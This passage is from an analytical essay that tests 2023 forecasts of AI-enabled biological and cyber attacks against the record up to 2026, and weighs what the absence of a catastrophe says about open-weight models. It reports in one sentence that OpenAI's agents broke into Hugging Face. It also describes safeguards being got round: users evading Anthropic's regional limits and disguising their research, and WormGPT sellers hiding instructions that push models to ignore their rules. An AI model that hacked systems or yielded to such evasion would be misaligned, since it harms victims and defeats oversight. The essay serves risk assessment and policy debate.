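- **An attack will happen.** One confirmed case would settle this. Without one, a forecast that gives no date can't fail.

Amodei made the first claim directly in his testimony and suggested the next two. If models could fill in all the missing pieces, they should help people, and Anthropic would have reason to say so. None of the warnings described here included a date for an attack. Amodei said that models "could" widen the range of people able to carry one out, which may be true even if nobody tries.

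Amodei's forecast was for some time between July 2025 and July 2026, so events before mid-2025 could not refute it, and it implied nothing alarming about the open models released before then. He named open models as a route to misuse, along with stealing a model or building one from scratch, but only if "powerful enough" open models became available.

### How the forecasts scored

The table scores each forecast against events up to late 2026. The UK paper's "by 2025" is vague, but the paper also refers to "the next 18 months", a period that ended in April 2025.

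| Forecast | Claim | Came due | Record | Score | About open models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: models could supply every missing step | Knowledge | July 2025 to July 2026 | Models beat most virologists at troubleshooting; no public test covers every step | Largely right | As one route to misuse |
| Amodei, by implication: developers will see a threshold approaching | Threshold | July 2025 to July 2026 | Three developers added safeguards between May and August 2025 | Right | No |
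| Anthropic's post: models could help attackers more than the internet does | Help | July 2025 to July 2026 | Gains in planning and computer-based tasks, no clear gain in the laboratory | Partly right | Not specifically |
| Soice and colleagues: untrained people will have easy access to dangerous viruses | Help | No date | Few novices completed harmless laboratory tasks, with or without models | Unsupported, but its condition may not have been met | Open models were among those used |
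| UK: open models highly unlikely to overtake the leading closed ones | Knowledge | 2025 | None did | Right | Yes |
| UK: AI unlikely to automate hacking fully | Knowledge | 2025 | The best models of 2024 struggled with beginner tasks | Right | No |
| UK: supply chains will hold back sophisticated physical attacks | Attack | 2025 | No known biological attack enabled by AI | Right, but weakly tested | No |
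| Sceptics: models add little to the internet | Help | No date | Right for laboratory work in 2025, wrong for computer-based tasks | Partly right | Yes |
| Sceptics: knowledge isn't the main obstacle | Help | No date | Most laboratory novices failed even with a model's help | Mostly supported | Yes |
| 1a3orn: doubt that chemistry agents will be useful | Knowledge | No date | Agents now carry out much of the work in some cyberattacks | Probably wrong about agents in general | No |

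The threshold forecast was the most accurate on timing. Anthropic added its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 22 months after the testimony, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar decisions that summer. Anthropic's decision is weak confirmation because the company had also made the forecast, so the other two are better evidence. All three companies said only that they couldn't rule the danger out, which is less than Amodei had forecast.

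The UK government published a scale for its wording, so its forecasts can receive numerical scores. The Brier score is a common measure of a forecast's accuracy:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

| Event | Wording | Probability | Happened by 2025? | Score, using the midpoint |
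|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models overtake the leading closed ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% | No | 0.02 |
| AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% | No | 0.09 |
| Supply chains still hold back sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain | 95–100% | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Below 0.01 |

The average score is about 0.04, which is good, but three forecasts are too few to show skill. Someone who assumed that nothing dramatic would happen within 18 months would have scored better.

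The forecast about open models was also closer to failing than its score suggests. A companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), predicted that open models would "improve behind the Frontier". They did, but Llama 3.1 405B used about 47 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B a year earlier, and for a few weeks in summer 2024 it counted as level with the best closed model under Epoch AI's lenient rule.

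### Expert forecasts since 2023

Specialists have also made numerical forecasts, with errors in both directions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also said how their estimates would change if language models reached various levels of ability.

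The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect a model to do this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The institute later surveyed another 77 people about a similar outbreak, this time also counting any that caused $1 trillion in damage. Models had by then reached the level that experts in the first study had linked to a fivefold increase in risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median estimate was still 0.3%, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the risk had risen to 1.5%. The estimate may have stayed the same partly because the two studies had different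 participants. Another possible reason is that experts in the first study treated the virology score as a sign of much wider ability, which a model can lack and still pass the test.

The 77 people also forecast the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, and nearly all the groups overestimated how well the novices would do. The table shows median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete the three core tasks.

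| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 experienced forecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 participants | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst forecasts. The groups were small, so Parry and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about who forecasts best. But the pattern fits experts' common tendency to forget how hard a task is for beginners.

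Three months later, 65 of the participants learned the real results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the chance of an outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected that if Active Site repeated the trial with newer models, the success rate with models would be 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A high test score had apparently not worried them, but if a repeat instead found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%.

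Experts in the first study put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They estimated that a set of safeguards would cut the risk to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase due to AI. The safeguards included keeping the weights of the most advanced models private, preventing users from getting round refusals, and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts judged these measures together, so their estimates don't isolate the effect of keeping weights private.

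### Two mistakes in reading the record

A trial from early 2024 found no significant uplift, which is roughly consistent with Amodei's forecast. He had said that the models of 2023 were unreliable and that the danger was two to three years away.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a result should change anyone's mind:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the forecast is right ÷ chance of the result if it is wrong)

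Suppose someone gives the forecast a 50% chance of being right, and an early-2024 trial had a 90% chance of finding nothing significant if the forecast was right and a 95% chance if it was wrong. The 90% and 95% are invented, but they should be close together because the forecast made no claim about 2024. If the trial found nothing significant, the person's confidence in the forecast would fall only from 50% to 49%.

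The Active Site trial took place in the summer of 2025, as Amodei's forecast was coming due, so its result matters more. The trial had about a 64% chance of finding no significant effect if the models doubled the odds of success, and about a 95% chance if they had no effect. For someone evenly split between those two possibilities, the lack of a significant result alone should lower confidence in a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The slightly lower success rate among people with models is a little more evidence against a doubling, while their progress on the smaller steps is evidence for one.

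The early-2024 trials count more heavily against the claim by Soice and colleagues that chatbots available in 2023 already increased the risk. RAND's trial tested models from summer 2023 on a longer planning task of the same kind and, unlike the classroom exercise, had a comparison group. Teams with a model did no better than teams without one.

A high test score does not prove that a model helps people. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* reports that the AI systems tested outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting problems in the experts' own specialities, with o3 doing best. A few months later, Active Site gave its novices access to o3, and they were no more likely than the internet-only group to complete the core tasks.

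The scores still support Amodei's claim about knowledge. They also suggest that open models had some of this knowledge before the period he predicted, since Qwen2.5 72B matched GPT-4 on questions close to biological weapons in September 2024. The trials give much weaker support to the separate claim that this knowledge would have helped a novice.

### The misuse of Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes real users' activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, work on conventional weapons and biological misuse.

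*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic found five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. In two, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function research, which enhances dangerous viruses in order to study them. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes a scientist who asked for help with a grant application for such work. The scientists had got round Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research.

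Gain-of-function research can be legitimate and may lead to vaccines. Anthropic didn't name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims. It saw the cases as evidence of links between state actors of concern and significant research that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

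These cases don't confirm the 2023 forecasts. Amodei, like Soice and colleagues, worried about people without the necessary skills, while the people Anthropic found were scientists. Anthropic also didn't measure how much better those scientists did with Claude.

The biology chapter is more useful for judging the open models of 2024. Anthropic says its 2025 tests clearly placed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were weaker than Opus 4 in general ability, so they were probably below that level too. This is one company's judgement of its own products, but it provides some evidence about trained scientists, and trials of novices provide almost none.

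The evidence of harm is much stronger for hacking. Anthropic describes a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each attacked multiple victims with Claude's help. It says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. In one campaign, a criminal stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a software company, and AI agents did nearly all the work. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

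This supports the UK's forecast that AI would "almost certainly" let less sophisticated attackers carry out attacks previously beyond them, although most of the evidence dates from after the forecast's deadline. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and had no comparison with similar attackers who lacked AI, so its claim about skilled operators is an informed estimate, not a measurement of uplift.

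Anthropic could see this activity because Claude runs on its servers. In one of the weapons cases, though, someone in China used Claude to build software for jamming enemy radar and suppressing air defences, and connected the software to another model running on a private network. Anthropic could ban the accounts it found but had no control over the other model, which it did not name.

### The remaining claim

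According to Transformer, no AI-enabled biological attack was known by early 2026. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, published in May 2026, says many of the expected threats "remain hypothetical". It argues that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt.

That preference may lead them to use chatbots for simpler attacks. Ingram's *The handler was the app* describes a study by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, published in July 2026 and based on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival group in West Africa. In one account, fighters asked a chatbot how to get motorcycles across the trenches around a military base, practised what it suggested and then captured the base. If the account is accurate, AI has already contributed to a deadly type of attack, though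 a conventional one. Nobody can tell whether the fighters would have found another way across.

The two-to-three-year forecast reappeared in a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. In the survey, which Bettelheim and Owens cite, 70% believed AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. Because the figure combines the two answers, it doesn't show how many thought Amodei's warning had already come true.

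Some researchers now write forecasts that are easier to check. On 15 October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Juelich, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and Jordi Weinstock. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. For open-weight models, the distributors would presumably include the websites that host the weights.

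The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. The predictions describe the circumstances of an attack, so most of them can be scored only if one takes place. Most forecasts from 2023 were instead about what models would be able to do.

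## What the absence of a catastrophe says about open models

By October 2026, Llama 2 had been publicly available for more than three years and Llama 3.1 for more than two, and nobody had traced a catastrophe to either. Supporters of open models often conclude from this that publishing weights is safe.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 2026, makes a milder version of this argument. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter in a 2026 speech at the United Nations. He called the cyber and biological dangers "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to AI with fifteenth-century limits on the printing press, according to the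 transcript in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026).

Written out in full, the argument from a quiet record runs as follows:

1. Developers have published the weights of capable models since 2023.
2. Nobody has traced a catastrophe to those models.
3. If publishing weights were dangerous, a catastrophe would probably have happened by now, and investigators would have recognised the model's part in it.
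4. Publishing weights is therefore safe.

The first two statements are true, but "capable" is ambiguous. A model can write good essays and working code without being able to help anyone make a weapon. A catastrophe would have been likely by now only if the models could give an attacker real help and enough people wanted to use that help.

### How much evidence two quiet years provide

The claim to test is that a model able to guide a novice through making a weapon would lead to attacks if its weights were public. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the quiet record as evidence depends on a ratio:

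ratio = chance of a quiet record if the claim is true ÷ chance of a quiet record if it is false

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1% without any help from AI. If the open models of 2023 and 2024 were too weak to help, the chance stayed at 0.1%. Two years without a catastrophe then had a 99.8% chance, whether or not releasing a more dangerous model would have raised the risk. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the absence of a catastrophe is no evidence about how dangerous releasing such a model would be.

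If the models were above the dangerous level, the record starts to count, but how much depends on how often attacks would follow. With a 1% yearly chance of an attack, the calculation for two years is:

(0.99 ÷ 0.999)² ≈ 0.98

The table repeats this calculation with other invented figures. The last column shows how much two years without a catastrophe should change the confidence of someone who began 50% confident in the claim.

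| Yearly chance of an attack if the claim is true | Ratio after two quiet years | Ratio after ten quiet years | Confidence after two quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.91 | Just under 50% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.35 | 45% |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.03 | 33% |

Suppose the claim is that open models raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.1% to 1%. It would take about 77 years without an attack to halve the odds that this claim is true. Yet the rise would be serious. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the rise would add 900 expected deaths a year, even though 98 out of every 100 two-year periods would still pass without an attack.

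The Forecasting Research Institute's experts linked strong virology skill in models to a rise of about this size, from 0.3% to 1.5%. Two years without a catastrophe would again give a ratio of about 0.98. If someone found those estimates reasonable in 2024, the lack of a catastrophe since then gives them almost no reason to change their mind.

People are also unsure whether the models of 2024 were dangerous. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that they were, and that dangerous models would raise the yearly chance of an attack to 30%. The chance of two quiet years is then 0.9 × 0.998 + 0.1 × 0.49, or about 0.95, compared with 0.998 if dangerous models would have no effect. The ratio of these two chances is about 0.95, so two quiet years are only weak evidence against this person's view, even though it implies that dangerous models would cause frequent attacks.

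Failed attempts would be more common than successful ones, so the absence of any attempt would be better evidence than the absence of a catastrophe. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe means roughly one attempt every five years, and a 0.1% chance means one every 50. Two years without any attempt would be about 0.7 times as likely at the higher risk as at the lower. But governments may keep foiled plots secret, and developers get no logs when people run downloaded models.

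### What defenders of openness can fairly claim

The absence of a catastrophe is evidence against the claim that the models of 2023 were already very dangerous. If someone was 50% confident that Llama 2 had raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 30%, three years without one should cut their confidence to about 26%.

It is harder to find people who predicted attacks so frequent that the lack of a catastrophe would count heavily against them. Neither of the 2023 warnings, by Gopal and colleagues and by Soice and colleagues, made that prediction. Brent and McKelvey judged that Llama 3.1 could guide someone making a weapon, but they predicted no rate of attacks, and a 1% chance of an attack each year would easily fit the record. The laboratory trial of novices is much stronger evidence against their view than the lack of a catastrophe.

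Defenders of open models can also point to benefits that people have had from the start. In its 2024 comment to a US government consultation, OpenAI, which mostly sells access to closed models, listed academic research on the internals of models, use on people's own devices and creative modification. Open models have also helped with cybersecurity. According to CBS News, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, and the company used open-weight models to help with the investigation.

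Some supporters of open models think closed AI is the greater danger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a statement that proprietary AI's short-term dangers to society are "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from misuse of open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues more moderately that open models prevent a few companies from holding too much power.

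These benefits help to justify past releases, especially if the models gave attackers little help. They don't show that the models were harmless, and they can't settle whether to publish a stronger one, because its benefits may be similar and its risks much greater. The number of users doesn't help much either, because the risk of catastrophe depends on how many of them want to cause one. Meta reported a billion downloads of Llama, according to AIM Research's *Yann LeCun Calls LLMs 'Token Generators' While Llama Hits a Billion Downloads*, but the number of people behind those downloads who had that aim may be close to zero.

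### Stronger models have a shorter record

Critics of openness reply that open models were weak for most of the years without a catastrophe. Open models had roughly caught up with Claude Opus 4 in general ability by the summer of 2025, so the record for models at that level is little more than a year long. The strongest open model at any moment also has the shortest record, because a new and very capable one has appeared every few weeks since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, according to *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI.

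GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, is a good example. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Anthropic argued in late September that the model poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic sells a competing closed product, so its judgement isn't neutral. But the absence of a disaster by October does little to refute its claim. Even if GLM-5.3 had raised the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack to 10%, two months without one would be only about 2% less likely than if the model had changed nothing.

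Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, asks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) whether he misjudged the danger of open models after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that people had begun to call "Black October". He describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but he also thinks the strain on the people who respond to such flaws looks like the system working. Disclosures let defenders fix flaws, so a surge of them isn't a catastrophe, and this one doesn't connect any attack to an open model. Still, it makes the absence of a catastrophe in 2023 and 2024 a poor guide to the years ahead.

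Critics also say that misuse of open models may go unseen. Running Claude on its own servers helped Anthropic find the scientists who disguised their research. The signatories of the letter Microsoft published acknowledge that people can modify open models in ways that are difficult to trace.

Poor visibility weakens the record more for hacking than for biology. People would notice a mass-casualty attack, although they might mistake an engineered outbreak for a natural one. A company that suffers a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used, or whether they used one. If investigators could link only half of all attacks to an open model, a 30% yearly chance of an attack would mean a 15% yearly chance of a traced one. Two years without a traced attack would then have a probability of 0.85², or about 0.72, compared with 0.49 if investigators could trace every attack, so the absence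 of traced attacks would be much weaker evidence against dangerous capability. Poor visibility isn't evidence that secret misuse is happening, though.

Both sides say they want evidence, but they disagree about when it should be required. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that the company had never advocated banning open models. He argued that mandatory testing of both open and closed models before release should determine whether open models pose more risk. The letter's signatories also support testing, but tying protections to demonstrated harm means waiting until someone has been harmed. That is sensible for small, frequent harms, where early cases do limited damage and warn of later ones. But if a model helps cause a pandemic, the first case may itself be catastrophic, and by then nobody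 can withdraw the weights.

### Fraud and malware

There is evidence of open models being used for lesser crimes. WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, went on sale in July 2023, the month Meta released Llama 2. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, WormGPT's creator reportedly built it on GPT-J, an older open model with only 6 billion parameters. The creator claimed to have fine-tuned it on malware data, and the training material allegedly also included phishing templates.

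Later sellers didn't need to retrain a model. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* describes two newer versions that researchers at Cato Networks, another security company, examined. One ran on Mixtral and the other on xAI's Grok, and the sellers had written hidden instructions that pushed the models to ignore their own rules.

These are well-documented cases of people selling open models from before 2025 for criminal use, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm followed, because they describe the products and not the victims. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes such chatbots as useful for phishing messages and simple malware, but far less useful for long attacks without human help. The version built on Grok also suggests that Mixtral's marginal risk was modest.

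Larger claims about misuse need care. In January 2026, researchers from SentinelOne and Censys reported on open models running on computers exposed to the internet. Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* presents this as a vulnerability. But according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, hackers are already exploiting thousands of such models for scams and other crimes. An exposed computer gives criminals an opportunity, and counting each one as a crime would greatly overstate the record of misuse. The models included Llama and Google's Gemma, which both have versions from before and after the end of 2024, so the findings can't be attributed to the earlier models alone.

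The use of open models for fraud doesn't show that they could have helped cause a catastrophe, because criminals could find a market for GPT-J, which was far weaker than even Llama 2 70B. The lack of a catastrophe also doesn't show that open models did no harm.

Fraud is common, so an absence of reported misuse is stronger evidence about fraud than about rarer harms, but only for the model in question. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and watched public forums for signs of misuse between them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says that the company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no working code or instructions for doing so. If it had, it could still have delayed the largest version. OpenAI was probably right that GPT-2 was of little use to criminals, but four years later WormGPT,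 a chatbot marketed to criminals, was on sale.
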